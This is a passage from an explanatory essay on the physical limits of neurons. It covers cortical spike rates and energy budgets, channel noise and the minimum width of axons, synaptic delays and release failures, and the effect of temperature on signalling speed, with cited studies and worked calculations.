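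| Lennie's best estimate | 0.16 | 1 in 625 | 30 million |
| The same, with cheaper spikes | 0.22 | 1 in 450 | 42 million |
| Lennie's most generous case | 0.94 | 1 in 106 | 180 million |

Fewer than 1 per cent of cortical neurons could fire at 100 spikes a second at the same time, even if all the others were silent. The real share would be smaller, because the others do fire sometimes.

Electrode recordings usually suggest higher averages. Howarth and colleagues, for example, assume 4 spikes a second for rats. But researchers using electrodes find neurons by detecting their spikes, so they tend to miss the quiet ones. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons are quiet enough to be missed, and that many published averages are therefore about ten times too high. The rat figure would then drop to 0.4 spikes a second, much closer to the human estimates.

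### Whether energy keeps the average low

Ion channels cannot explain such a low average. In *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* (2023), Wilbers, Metodieva and colleagues made human pyramidal neurons fire 200 spikes in a row at 70 a second, more than 300 times the average rate. They also cite recordings from people doing tasks such as reading, in which neurons went from near silence to 10–50 spikes a second.

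Lennie's calculation does not prove that neurons fire rarely because of energy limits. Lennie took the energy that the cortex uses and calculated how much firing it could support. The resulting rate would be low even if neurons fired rarely for some other reason, such as having little to respond to.

The amount of energy needed is more persuasive. By Lennie's estimate, a cortex whose neurons averaged 100 spikes a second would use 79 times as much energy as a real one. That is about seven times what the whole body normally uses. Even an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain's present supply.

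There is also some direct evidence that brains limit their energy use. Wilbers and colleagues cite a finding that neurons in underfed mice save energy by responding less precisely, which suggests that a better-fed brain uses the extra energy to respond more precisely. High sustained rates also occur where they add relatively little to total energy use. Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fire steadily at about 50 spikes a second, but there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell. Howarth and colleagues calculate that doubling the Purkinje cells' rate would raise the signalling energy of the cerebellar cortex by 8 per cent, while doubling the granule cells' rate, from 3 spikes a second to 6, would raise it by 17 per cent.

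It is less clear why the cortex spreads its spikes over so many neurons. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013) simulated neurons of different sizes and measured how much information their spikes carried. At 50 spikes a second, a cell 8 micrometres across conveyed 3.5 bits per spike, compared with 1.5 bits for a cell 2 micrometres across. But the larger cells used more energy per bit, so the most energy-efficient way to send information was through many small neurons at low rates. However, the simulations used squid ion channels, which make spikes less energy-efficient than a mammal's.

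Delvendahl argues instead for fewer neurons that fire faster. One neuron firing 20 times a second can convey the same average rate as four firing 5 times a second, and a brain with fewer neurons is smaller and uses less energy at rest.

Lennie's figures give this argument some support. A silent human neuron uses about 860 million molecules of ATP a second to hold its resting voltage, about as much as it would use to fire one spike every three seconds. If one neuron replaced four that each fired at the average rate of 0.16 spikes a second, and it fired all their spikes with the same energy per spike, the total energy used on spikes and resting voltages would fall by about half.

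If saving energy were all that mattered, we might expect the cortex to have fewer neurons, each firing more often. Neurons that rarely fire are presumably useful because each responds to something different. Wilbers and colleagues mention "concept neurons" in the human temporal lobe, which typically respond to only about 0.5 per cent of concepts and so seldom fire.

The energy limit therefore applies most clearly to the total number of spikes. On Lennie's best estimate, the cortex has enough energy for around 3 billion spikes a second, however they are divided among its neurons. A larger energy supply would raise that total.

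### Faster recovery in human neurons

Evolution could still improve the channels, and may have done so in human neurons. Some researchers have looked for a link between such improvements and intelligence.

Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied 46 patients who had surgery for epilepsy or tumours. To reach the diseased area, surgeons had to remove a small block of apparently healthy cortex from the temporal lobe. The researchers kept slices of this tissue alive, recorded from its neurons, and compared the results with the patients' IQ tests from shortly before the operation.

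Patients with higher IQ scores tended to have neurons with longer dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input (correlation 0.51, 72 neurons from 25 patients). Their spikes also tended to rise faster. In 129 neurons from 31 patients, the correlation between IQ and rise speed was 0.41 for the first spike in a train and 0.46 for later spikes, at 20 to 40 a second. At those rates, spikes kept 84 per cent of their initial speed in the 10 patients with scores above 100 and 74 per cent in the 21 with scores below 100.

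In computer models of the same cells, longer dendrites made spikes start more abruptly. As a result, the largest neurons could time their spikes to inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, compared with about 200 for the smaller ones. This is a plausible way that fast spikes might help a person think, but it involves the timing of spikes rather than how many a neuron can fire.

With only 25 patients, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.15 to 0.75, and the typical patient contributed only two or three neurons from a single patch of cortex. The correlations account for 14 to 26 per cent of the variation in IQ. *What single neurons can tell us*, a commentary on the study, also notes that properties of neurons explain only a minority of this variation.

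A correlation also cannot show that fast spikes make people more intelligent, because a common cause, such as genes or nutrition, might affect both. Illness might also affect both, although Goriounova and colleagues found no link between their measurements and how long patients had been ill or how often they had seizures. All but five of the patients were taking drugs for epilepsy, and several of those drugs, including carbamazepine, act on sodium channels.

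Wilbers and colleagues examined sodium channels in tissue from 19 patients and 43 mice. After 200 spikes at 70 a second, the spikes of human neurons still rose at 75 per cent of their initial speed, compared with 56 per cent in mice. The researchers then pulled small patches of membrane from the cell bodies and measured the currents through them. Human sodium channels opened and inactivated more slowly than those of mice, but they recovered faster. At the resting voltage, 81 per cent of the human channels were ready to open, compared with 63 per cent in mice.

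The researchers gave simulated mouse channels human properties a few at a time to find out which of these differences mattered. Human plugging and recovery properties made the sodium current as steady as in real human cells, but human opening properties did not make it any steadier. So human neurons seem to sustain their spikes by easing the same bottleneck that sets the refractory period. The drawback is that more sodium enters as each spike falls, so the cell has to pump more out.

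This experiment provides more evidence about mechanism than the IQ study does, but the patches came from the cell body, while spikes begin at the start of the axon. Comparing two species also cannot show whether the human or the mouse channels are unusual, or whether the difference is related to intelligence.

Wilbers and colleagues do not know what makes the human channels different. The genes for sodium and potassium channels vary little between species, so they suspect smaller modifications, such as different helper proteins attached to the channels or chemical changes after the cell has made them.

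## Channel noise: how random proteins limit small neurons

An ion channel is so small that heat can open or shut it, because the moving molecules around it occasionally knock its gate from one position to the other. Voltage changes how likely the gate is to be open but does not determine exactly when it moves. Even at a steady voltage, a single channel therefore switches at random between passing its full current and passing none. The resulting fluctuations in a neuron's voltage are called channel noise.

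When there are many channels, the flips mostly cancel out. Suppose that a patch of membrane has N channels that open independently, each with probability p. On average Np of them are open, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative size of the fluctuations:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

If each channel is open half the time, the number of open channels typically varies by 10 per cent in a patch of 100 channels and by 1 per cent in a patch of 10,000. Cutting the noise to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many channels.

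The fluctuations are larger relative to the mean near the resting voltage, where few channels are open. If p is 0.01, they are about 100 per cent of the mean for 100 channels and 10 per cent for 10,000. White, Rubinstein and Kay (2000) point out in *Channel noise in neurons* that the feedback that drives a spike amplifies these fluctuations. A sodium channel that opens by chance makes its neighbours more likely to open too. In one set of simulations they review, a patch of membrane fired without input unless it had more than about 20,000 sodium channels.

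Real nerves show the effect as well. In the 1930s, the physiologist Pecher found that nerve fibres have no exact threshold. A pulse of current slightly below the usual threshold sometimes triggered a spike, and one slightly above it sometimes failed to trigger one. Later experiments by Sigworth showed that channel noise is large enough to explain this.

### Why thin axons are noisier

A thin axon has fewer channels, and each channel that opens changes the voltage more.

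The number of channels that take part in a spike depends on how much membrane the current reaches. An axon's circumference is proportional to its diameter d, and current spreads along it for a distance proportional to √d, so the number of channels is proportional to d^(3/2). In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) combine this with the formula above and find that the relative noise is proportional to d^(−3/4). An axon a tenth as wide has about a thirtieth as many channels taking part and 5.6 times the relative noise.

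By a rough calculation, one sodium channel can raise the voltage of a very thin axon by several millivolts. An open sodium channel typically has a conductance of about 20 picosiemens. At rest, the membrane is about 115 millivolts below sodium's equilibrium potential, so the channel passes about 2.3 picoamperes. In a 100-micrometre stretch of axon 0.1 micrometres wide, a channel that stays open for a millisecond raises the voltage by about 7 millivolts if no charge leaks away. If the axon is 1 micrometre wide, the rise is only about 0.7 millivolts. Most openings are much shorter than a millisecond, but an axon has so many channels that one occasionally stays open unusually long.

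### How thin an axon can be

Recording from very thin axons is difficult, so the evidence for a minimum diameter comes mainly from simulations. In *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated bare axons a millimetre long and between 0.025 and 3 micrometres wide, in which every channel opened and closed at random. Below 0.1 micrometres, a single open channel could bring the axon to threshold, and the axon fired more than 5 spontaneous spikes a second. Doubling or halving the density of channels had little effect on this critical diameter.

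In 2005, Faisal, Laughlin and John White ran more detailed simulations of axons from the squid and the rodent cortex. According to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, spontaneous spikes became significant, at more than one every 50 seconds, in axons 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres wide, with the rodent axon at the lower end of that range. In thinner axons the rate rose exponentially, and at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres the spontaneous spikes drowned out the signal.

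Lennie estimates that the average neuron in the human cortex fires once every six seconds. At that rate, one false spike every 50 seconds would make about one spike in nine false. Five false spikes a second would outnumber the real ones by about 30 to one. Long axons should have more false spikes than short ones, because a spontaneous spike can start anywhere along the membrane.

Many real axons are only slightly wider than the simulated limit. Parallel fibres, the thin axons of the cerebellum's granule cells, average 0.2 micrometres. The C-fibres that carry pain signals are 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres wide, and the local branches of pyramidal cells' axons average 0.3 micrometres. The thinnest fibres that Faisal and Laughlin knew of in 2002 were 0.1 micrometres wide, the same as the simulated limit.

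Newer microscopy complicates this match. Anatomists usually preserve tissue with chemicals that make thin axons look like smooth tubes. In *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, Griswold, Bonilla-Quintana and colleagues (2024) instead froze mouse brain tissue under high pressure. Its bare axons looked like strings of pearls, with swellings about 0.2 micrometres wide joined by connectors about 0.06 micrometres wide. The researchers saw the same shape in living neurons, and when they added a standard preservative, the pearls disappeared within five minutes.

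The connectors are thinner than the simulated minimum, but this does not refute it, because each is less than half a micrometre long and current spreads across many swellings at once. The noise therefore depends on the whole string. A model that treats the swellings and connectors as short cylinders, with the dimensions that Griswold and colleagues measured in fresh brain tissue, responds to a small current about as strongly as a smooth axon 0.09 micrometres wide. That width is within the range where the simulated axons broke down. Either many real axons work closer to the limit than older measurements suggested, or the simulations overestimate the noise.

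The connectors show that axon membrane can form a tube 0.06 micrometres wide, so something else must keep whole axons from being that thin. Channel noise is a plausible reason.

### Errors in timing

A spike that starts correctly can still arrive early or late. To measure this, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated an axon 0.2 micrometres wide and 2 millimetres long. They applied the same 10-second fluctuating current 60 times, so only the random behaviour of the channels differed between runs.

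The timing of a given spike varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.38 milliseconds at the start of the axon and about 0.6 milliseconds at the far end. The axon also fired about one spontaneous spike a second. Together, these errors reduced the information carried by each spike from about 3.5 bits to 2.6.

The timing varies because a spike's speed depends on the few sodium channels that open at its leading edge, before the voltage there has risen much. If slightly more of them than usual open by chance, the spike speeds up. Occasionally several channels open together some way ahead of the spike and bring their patch of membrane close to threshold. The spike then jumps several hundred micrometres and arrives a few milliseconds early.

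In separate simulations of single spikes, fewer than 1 per cent were lost along the axon, even when it was only 0.08 micrometres wide. Once the voltage has passed threshold, each sodium channel is likely to open, and a spike fails only if many channels stay shut at the same time.

The size of the timing errors depends on how the simulation represents the channels. A channel passes through several closed and inactivated states before it opens. An earlier simulation that made only the final step random produced timing errors of just 0.001 to 0.01 milliseconds. When Faisal and Laughlin made every step random, a population of channels could stay unusually ready to open for many milliseconds, which let some spikes travel persistently faster than others.

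Thicker axons transmit spikes with more precise timing. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulations, unmyelinated axons were reliable above 0.5 micrometres in diameter. Measurements on myelinated axons several micrometres wide, from cats and frogs, show timing errors of about 0.01 milliseconds.

For thin axons, they suggested growing neurons over an array of tiny electrodes. Ten years later, Radivojevic, Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking individual action potentials throughout mammalian axonal arbors*, did this with neurons from rat cortex on a chip with 11,011 electrodes. They triggered spikes near the start of an axon and timed each one as it passed electrodes along the branches. They combined signals from neighbouring electrodes because a spike in a thin axon is otherwise hard to tell from the background.

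The researchers recorded more than 8 million spikes and found no failures. Over a millimetre of axon, arrival times varied by about 0.1 milliseconds. When the researchers triggered 100 spikes in a row at 100 a second, the last spike travelled about 20 per cent more slowly than the first, and its timing varied about 12 per cent more. This fits Faisal and Laughlin's prediction that timing varies more when fewer sodium channels are available, although the researchers did not measure how many were.

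Timing errors were smaller in the real axons than in the simulated one. When Radivojevic and colleagues fitted their data, they assumed that the variance grows in proportion to distance, and their fit gives an error of about 0.14 milliseconds after 2 millimetres. In the simulation, the same distance added about 0.46 milliseconds to the error already present at the start, roughly three times as much.

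There are reasons to expect a difference. The simulated axon had squid channels, which normally work in the cold. Faisal and Laughlin expect cold to increase noise because it keeps channels open longer. The cultured axons may also have been wider than axons in a brain. Griswold and colleagues found that the swellings and connectors of mouse neurons grown in a dish were 1.5 to 2 times as wide as those in fresh tissue.

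If the variance keeps growing at the measured rate, the error would reach only about a third of a millisecond after a centimetre, which is as long as the thin axons in the cortex and cerebellum get. Faisal and Laughlin predicted that cells at the ends of such axons could not reliably tell whether two spikes arrived within less than 5 to 10 milliseconds of each other. The recordings suggest that this limit is too high, at least for axons like the cultured ones. They do not test the prediction of spontaneous spikes, on which the minimum diameter depends.

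Noise may also change the shape of a spike. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, simulated a rat axon 0.2 micrometres wide and found that the width of its spikes varied by about 6 per cent. A wider spike lets more calcium into the synapse, which then tends to release more transmitter. They calculate that this could explain half the variability in the responses of cells that receive signals from parallel fibres. Researchers usually attribute that variability to the synapse, where release is partly random. An experiment would have to measure the spike in the axon to separate the two causes.

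### Precise spikes from noisy cells

Neurons can fire very consistently despite channel noise. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons from the rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spikes came at different times each time it was injected. When the current fluctuated, as a neuron's input does in a living brain, the neurons repeated their spikes precisely.

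A constant current can keep the voltage near threshold, where the random opening of a few channels determines when the next spike begins. A large, fast rise in the input moves the voltage through that range so quickly that random openings have little time to affect the spike's timing.

How reliably a neuron responds also depends on how fast its input fluctuates. White and colleagues describe an experiment on a motor neuron of the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which researchers scored how consistently the neuron responded to repeats of the same input. The score was 0.54 for an input that fluctuated at many rates, but 0.08 for a constant current. Removing the fluctuations near the neuron's preferred firing rate lowered the score to 0.19, while removing slower ones hardly changed it.

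So a neuron that responds irregularly to a constant current may be quite reliable in normal use. But these experiments test how spikes begin, and a spike that begins on time can still pick up errors as it travels along a thin axon. Much of the irregularity in a living brain probably has causes other than channel noise. White and colleagues write that random variation in synaptic input is often the main limit on reliability, and that channel noise matters most in particular cells and conditions.

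### Whether noise is useful

A moderate amount of noise can help a neuron detect a weak signal, an effect called stochastic resonance. If a signal rises and falls without ever reaching threshold, a noiseless neuron never fires. With some noise, the neuron fires now and then, mostly when the signal is near its peak, so its spikes carry information about the signal. With too much noise, it fires at any point in the signal's rise and fall.

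Bezrukov and Vodyanoy (1998) showed that the theory applies to ion channels and gave a laboratory example using alamethicin, a small molecule that forms channels in artificial membranes. This is good evidence that channels can benefit from noise, but it only weakly supports the idea that brains rely on it. In *Stochastic Resonance in Biology*, Hänggi claims only that some biological systems "may" use the effect. A neuron could also detect a weak signal with a lower threshold, so noise that helps at one threshold may not be worth keeping.

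More direct evidence comes from the entorhinal cortex, an area involved in memory and navigation. In some of its neurons, the voltage oscillates slowly below the threshold for firing. The sodium channels that drive these oscillations stay active for long periods and number only a few thousand, few enough for their noise to matter. Faisal and Laughlin cite experiments in which an electrode supplied such cells with the current that simulated channels would have passed, with or without the channels' randomness. The oscillations depended on the noise. Channel noise therefore affects how some real neurons behave, though this does not show that it benefits the animal.

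Randomness might also help an animal try out new behaviour. Some researchers have proposed that it lets a brain represent uncertainty by sampling different interpretations of the same input in turn. Both ideas require variable activity, but evidence that brains benefit from variability would not show that they benefit from noisy ion channels, because the variability could have another source. White and colleagues note that even neuron models without channel noise can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the input lead to very different responses.

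### What a quieter brain would cost

Channel noise sets a hard limit on how thin an axon can be. When one channel can trigger a spike, using more energy does not make the axon reliable. Faisal and Laughlin raised and lowered the density and conductance of the channels in thin axons by 50 per cent, and the axons either remained noisy or stopped firing. Channels that each passed far less current might allow thinner axons, because many would have to open to trigger a spike. The limit is therefore hard only for channels roughly like the known sodium and potassium channels in axons, which have conductances of 10 to 50 picosiemens.

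In wider axons and larger cells, noise is a limit because reducing it takes energy. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) modelled signalling by sodium and potassium channels and found that a certain number of channels conveys the most information per unit of energy. With fewer channels, noise destroys too much of the signal, and with more, the gain in information is too small for the extra energy used.

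In the simulations by Sengupta and colleagues, enlarging a cell's membrane from 1 to 300 square micrometres reduced the random part of its spike trains by 66 per cent, but energy use rose almost in proportion to the area. The cells conveyed the most information per second at 50 to 100 per cent of the squid axon's channel density, and the most information per unit of energy at 25 to 50 per cent. On this argument, some noise remains in brains because removing it would use more energy than the improvement justifies.

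That is plausible, but a model with an optimum does not prove that evolution reached it. The squid's channel density is above the most efficient range in these simulations. This is weak evidence about noise either way, because the squid's giant axon is so wide that channel noise hardly affects it.

Axon widths in the guinea pig optic nerve fit a limit on space and energy better than one set by channel noise. *How the optic nerve allocates space, energy capacity, and information* (2009) reports that these axons are most often about 0.7 micrometres wide and describes this as "near the lower limit set by channel noise". But this is several times the width at which simulated bare axons fail, and Liewald and colleagues found myelinated axons only 0.16 micrometres wide in the human brain. The distribution of widths in the optic nerve closely matches that of its firing rates, which suggests that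 wider axons carry more spikes. Doubling the information rate takes more than twice the space and energy, and most of the information travels at low rates in thin axons.

Space is especially limited in grey matter. Relative noise is proportional to d^(−3/4), so halving it requires an axon about 2.5 times as wide, with more than six times the volume. A cubic millimetre of grey matter contains up to 4 kilometres of axon, which fills about 28 per cent of the tissue if the average width is 0.3 micrometres. Widening the axons to 0.5 micrometres, the width at which Faisal and Laughlin's simulated axons became reliable, would nearly triple their volume and enlarge the grey matter by about half.

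## Proteins and chemistry: delays at synapses and what they buy

At most synapses, an arriving spike becomes a chemical signal and then an electrical one again. In a warm mammalian brain this can take as little as 150 microseconds, about as long as a spike takes to travel 30 micrometres along a thin bare axon. But other chemical signals take seconds, and many synapses fail to pass on most of the spikes that reach them.

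### One synapse, step by step

The spike opens voltage-gated calcium channels at the end of the axon. Calcium is scarce inside the cell, so it flows in and binds to a sensor protein on the vesicles, which are bubbles of membrane filled with transmitter. Other proteins, called SNAREs, then change shape, and *A theory of synaptic transmission* describes how the energy from this change pulls the vesicle and cell membranes together. The membranes fuse, and the transmitter spills into the gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. At fast synapses these receptors are ion channels, and the current they let through changes that cell's voltage.

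| Step | Approximate time at a fast, warm synapse |
|---|---|
| Calcium channels begin to open | tens of microseconds |
| Calcium reaches the sensor, 10–20 nanometres away | under 1 microsecond |
| A vesicle fuses | 60 microseconds after calcium enters |
| Transmitter crosses the gap of 20–40 nanometres | 1–3 microseconds |
| The first receptors open | tens of microseconds |
| The receiving cell's voltage peaks | 1–10 milliseconds |

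The main measurements come from Sabatini and Regehr (1996), *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*. They used optical methods to track the voltage and calcium current in axon endings from the rat cerebellum, and an electrode to record from the receiving cell. At body temperature, the receiving cell began to respond 150 microseconds after the start of the spike, and vesicle fusion lagged 60 microseconds behind calcium entry. That leaves about 90 microseconds for the calcium channels to begin opening and for the transmitter to cross the gap and open the first receptors.

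The two diffusion times are rough calculations. A molecule with diffusion coefficient D takes about

$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{2D}$$

to drift a distance x. Calcium and transmitter both have a D of very roughly 300 square micrometres per second, so they cover 20 nanometres in less than a microsecond. Because the distance is squared, a micrometre would take nearly 2 milliseconds and a millimetre almost half an hour. Chemical signalling is fast only over very short distances, and some synapses keep them very short indeed. Arai and Jonas (2014), in *Nanodomain coupling explains Ca2+ independence of transmitter release time course*, estimated the 10–20 nanometres between channel and sensor from the effect of calcium-binding chemicals on an inhibitory synapse in the mouse cerebellum.

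Proteins changing shape therefore take up nearly all of the 150 microseconds. The slowest step comes afterwards, when the current charges the receiving cell's membrane. One input rarely brings the cell to threshold, so it often fires only after other inputs arrive.

Some vesicles also fuse late. At synapses in the hippocampus, an area involved in memory, release can go on for hundreds of milliseconds after a spike, according to *Modelling Vesicular Release at Hippocampal Synapses*.

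### Why brains do not simply connect their neurons electrically

At an electrical synapse, the two cells are only 2 to 4 nanometres apart. Channels called gap junctions run through both membranes and carry current between the cells almost without delay. Most electrical synapses carry current in both directions. *Simple capacitor-switch model of excitatory and inhibitory neuron* notes that they often join small inhibitory neurons and help them fire at the same time.

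Replacing fast chemical synapses with electrical ones in a chain of ten neurons would save only about 1.5 milliseconds, because the receiving membrane still has to charge.

In return, the brain would lose most of its amplification. All the current at an electrical synapse comes from the sending cell. An axon ending 1 micrometre wide has about 3 square micrometres of membrane. If it shared the charge of a 100-millivolt spike with a neuron that had 10,000 square micrometres, the neuron's voltage would rise by about 0.03 millivolts. The rest of the axon would add some current, but a thin axon cannot supply much. At a chemical synapse, the transmitter only has to open channels, and the receiving cell's own ion gradients drive the current, so a tiny ending can affect a large cell.

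Chemical synapses can also reverse the sign of a signal. A spike raises the sending cell's voltage, and an electrical synapse mainly passes that rise on to the neighbouring cell. At a chemical synapse, the effect depends on the receptor. Glutamate, the most common excitatory transmitter, opens channels that let sodium in and push the cell towards threshold. GABA, the most common inhibitory transmitter, opens chloride channels, which usually hold the voltage down. Without inhibition, a network of neurons that excite each other would be hard to control.

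A third loss would be in learning. The standard description of a chemical synapse, which Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, also use, has three adjustable numbers: the number of release sites n, the chance p that a site releases a vesicle when a spike arrives, and the response q to one vesicle. If the sites act independently, the mean and variance of the response are

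$$\mu = npq, \qquad \sigma^2 = np(1-p)q^2$$

A change in any of the three can strengthen a synapse. Its strength also depends on its recent activity. Calcium from one spike takes about 100 milliseconds to clear completely, and any that remains when the next spike arrives makes release more likely. Electrical synapses can change strength too, but they have fewer ways to do it.

### Slow receptors

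Purves (2018), in *Neuroscience*, divides receptors into those that are ion channels and those that are separate from the channels they control. Most of the separate ones are G-protein-coupled receptors. When transmitter binds to one, the receptor changes shape and activates G proteins on the inner side of the membrane. The G proteins can drift to a nearby channel and open it, which takes tens of milliseconds. They can also switch on an enzyme that makes messenger molecules, which activate other enzymes that modify channels. That route can take seconds, and the effects can last for minutes.

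Vision begins with this kind of cascade. Visual pigments are G-protein-coupled receptors that respond to light instead of a transmitter. In the recordings that Donner (2021) collects in *Temporal vision*, a monkey's cone cell usually reaches its peak response 35 to 60 milliseconds after a brief flash. That is several hundred times the delay at a fast synapse.

The cascade's advantage is that each stage multiplies the signal. One pigment molecule activates many G proteins, and each enzyme they switch on can process many messenger molecules. As a result, a rod cell, the kind we use in dim light, can respond measurably to a single photon.

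Slow responses can be useful. In a photoreceptor, a long response lets the effects of separate photons add up, as a long exposure does in photography, but it also blurs anything that moves. Donner describes how cones shift this balance as the light gets brighter, with responses that are smaller and peak earlier. Elsewhere in the brain, slow receptors can raise or lower a neuron's excitability for seconds without a constant stream of spikes to maintain the change.

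### Why release often fails

A spike that reaches a small hippocampal synapse has only about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of releasing a vesicle, according to *Presynaptic endoplasmic reticulum regulates short-term plasticity in hippocampal synapses*. These synapses typically have just one or two release zones, too few to average out much of the randomness in release.

In 2002, William Levy and Robert Baxter argued that such failures save energy without losing information the neuron could have used. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs but can pass on the result only through its own spikes. If perfect synapses would deliver more information than the axon can send, some of them can fail without loss. Each failure saves the energy the receiving cell would have used to pump out the ions that entered.

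A simplified version of the argument gives a number. Suppose that many independent inputs each fire rarely, and that a fraction f of their spikes fail at random. About a fraction f of the variance in the summed input then comes from the failures, and the rest reflects which inputs fired. If the sum follows a bell curve, it carries about ½ log₂(1/f) bits. Setting this equal to the H bits that the axon can send in each time step gives

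$$f \approx 4^{-H}$$

An axon that fires in 5 per cent of time steps can send about 0.29 bits per step, so the best failure rate is 67 per cent. That figure is realistic but depends heavily on the firing rate. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, with steps of 10 milliseconds, the formula gives 98 per cent, above the 80 to 90 per cent in the hippocampus. The argument also assumes that the neuron needs only the sum of its inputs, though real dendrites may do more than add.

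Julia Harris, Renaud Jolivet and David Attwell (2012) looked at a single connection instead. If an axon contacts another neuron at only one site and no vesicle is released there, the spike doesn't reach the receiving cell. If it makes several contacts with the same neuron, a second vesicle mostly repeats the first one's information and uses as much energy. Release should therefore be less likely at each site when there are more sites. The measurements they cite from cortical and hippocampal synapses, quoted in BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, show this pattern. The last two columns follow from those figures if the sites are independent.

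| Release sites | Chance of release at each | Chance that at least one releases | Average vesicles per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.7 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25–0.4 | 68–87% | 1–1.6 |
| about 10 | about 0.1 | 65% | 1 |

The connection as a whole is therefore much more reliable than most of its sites. But a neuron that kept the total strength of each connection roughly constant, for any reason, would produce a similar pattern. And the hippocampal synapses with one or two zones and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of release do not fit this pattern.

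The general principle has better evidence. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, researchers used an electrode to make the synaptic current larger or smaller than normal in cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. Larger currents carried up to four times as much information, but information per unit of energy was highest near the current's natural size, at which only about one incoming spike in five triggers an outgoing one. The experiments varied the size of the current, not the chance of release, so they support Levy and Baxter's idea only indirectly.

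The answer also depends on which cell's energy one counts. *High-Probability Neurotransmitter Release Sites Represent an Energy-Efficient Design* compared nerve endings on fly muscles and found that those with more reliable sites released about twice as much transmitter per molecule of ATP. The best release probability was about 0.76. High reliability makes sense for the sending cell, which has to pump out the calcium even when no vesicle fuses. But *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* objects that the calculation leaves out the receiving cell, which uses most of the energy. The calculation also measures transmitter released, whereas Levy and Baxter were concerned with information.

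Random failures do not save energy in every network, either. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits. Compared with a network without failures, one that could learn a separate release probability for each synapse needed less energy, while one with the same fixed probability at every synapse needed more. Failures seem to save energy when they occur mostly at the least important synapses.

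Malkin and colleagues approached the question through recordings of synapses before and after they changed strength, from five published datasets. They modelled the sending cell's energy use as

$$E = \beta\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/4} + (1-\beta)\,n$$

where the first term stands for pumping out calcium, the second for maintaining vesicles, and β for their relative weight. At a fixed mean response, precision (one divided by the variance) is proportional to n times p/(1 − p). On the most efficient path, n grows in proportion to E and p/(1 − p) in proportion to E⁴, so precision grows as E⁵. The recorded synapses lay close to the lowest energy the model allows for their mean and variance. The model also predicted the variance after the change, which the researchers had kept out of the fit.

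However, Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy from the responses, in arbitrary units, and nobody measured it. They chose the energy terms that fitted best. If the formula is taken literally, a synapse could double its precision by using 15 per cent more energy, which makes it harder to explain why so many synapses are so imprecise.

Synaptic release does not have to be unreliable. Mossy fibre synapses can follow 1,000 spikes a second for short periods, and the single-site connections in the table succeed most of the time. Energy may well explain why other synapses do worse, although the small size of synapses, which lets a brain fit in more of them, may matter as much.

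### Warm brains are faster

Most protein reactions speed up two- to threefold for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so they run about three to six times as fast at 37 °C as at 20 °C. Warming can also change the order of events at a synapse. Sabatini and Regehr found that at room temperature, calcium enters the axon's ending while the spike is falling, as textbooks describe. At body temperature, the calcium channels open so quickly that much of the calcium enters while the spike is still rising.

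The swordfish hunts squid in water as cold as 3 °C, and a heating organ in one of its eye muscles keeps its eyes and brain 10 to 15 °C warmer than the water. Kerstin Fritsches, Richard Brill and Eric Warrant recorded the electrical responses of eyes from freshly caught fish on board ship, as innovations-report's *Predator fish heat their eyes to track prey* describes. They measured the fastest flicker to which the eye still responded. In *Warm eyes provide superior vision in swordfishes* (2005), they report that a heated eye can resolve changes more than ten times as fast as one at water temperature, depending on the depth.

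Live Science's *Fish Eyes Adjust Shutter Speed to Track Prey* puts the flicker limit at about 2 flickers a second at 6 °C and 40 at 21 °C. That is a twentyfold increase over 15 degrees. Reactions that speed up two- to threefold per 10 degrees would raise the limit only three- to fivefold, so this usual effect of warmth cannot be the whole explanation. Donner points out that the limit is the flicker rate at which the response disappears into noise, so it would fall further if cold also weakened the response.

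Bumblebees get a similar benefit as a by-product of moving. *Walking bumblebees see faster* reports that heat from the flight muscles warms the eyes of walking bees and speeds up the eyes' response to light.

Heating takes energy, and the swordfish saves some by warming only part of its body. Up to about 40 °C, then, energy limits temperature, because an animal can gain speed by using more food to keep warm. Mammals and birds already have most of that gain. A few degrees above 40 °C, many of their proteins start to lose their shape. Microbes in hot springs have proteins that tolerate much more heat, but no animal has a brain built from them.

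### Steeper than a transistor

Ion channels switch slowly but are very sensitive to voltage. In a conventional transistor that is barely on, the current consists of electrons with enough thermal energy to get over a barrier. Each electron carries one elementary charge, q, so lowering the barrier by a voltage V multiplies the number that cross by e^(qV/kT). The current therefore grows by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 25 millivolts. Making the transistor smaller or purer does not raise this limit.

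When a voltage-gated channel opens, many charges move together. Heiss and Flucher (2025), in *Voltage-sensing domains*, put the total at 8 to 12 elementary charges for the channel's four voltage sensors, and Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini (2023), in *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*, give 12 to 14. If z charges move in one step, the ratio of open to closed channels is

$$\frac{P_{\text{open}}}{P_{\text{closed}}} = e^{\,zq(V-V_{1/2})/kT}$$

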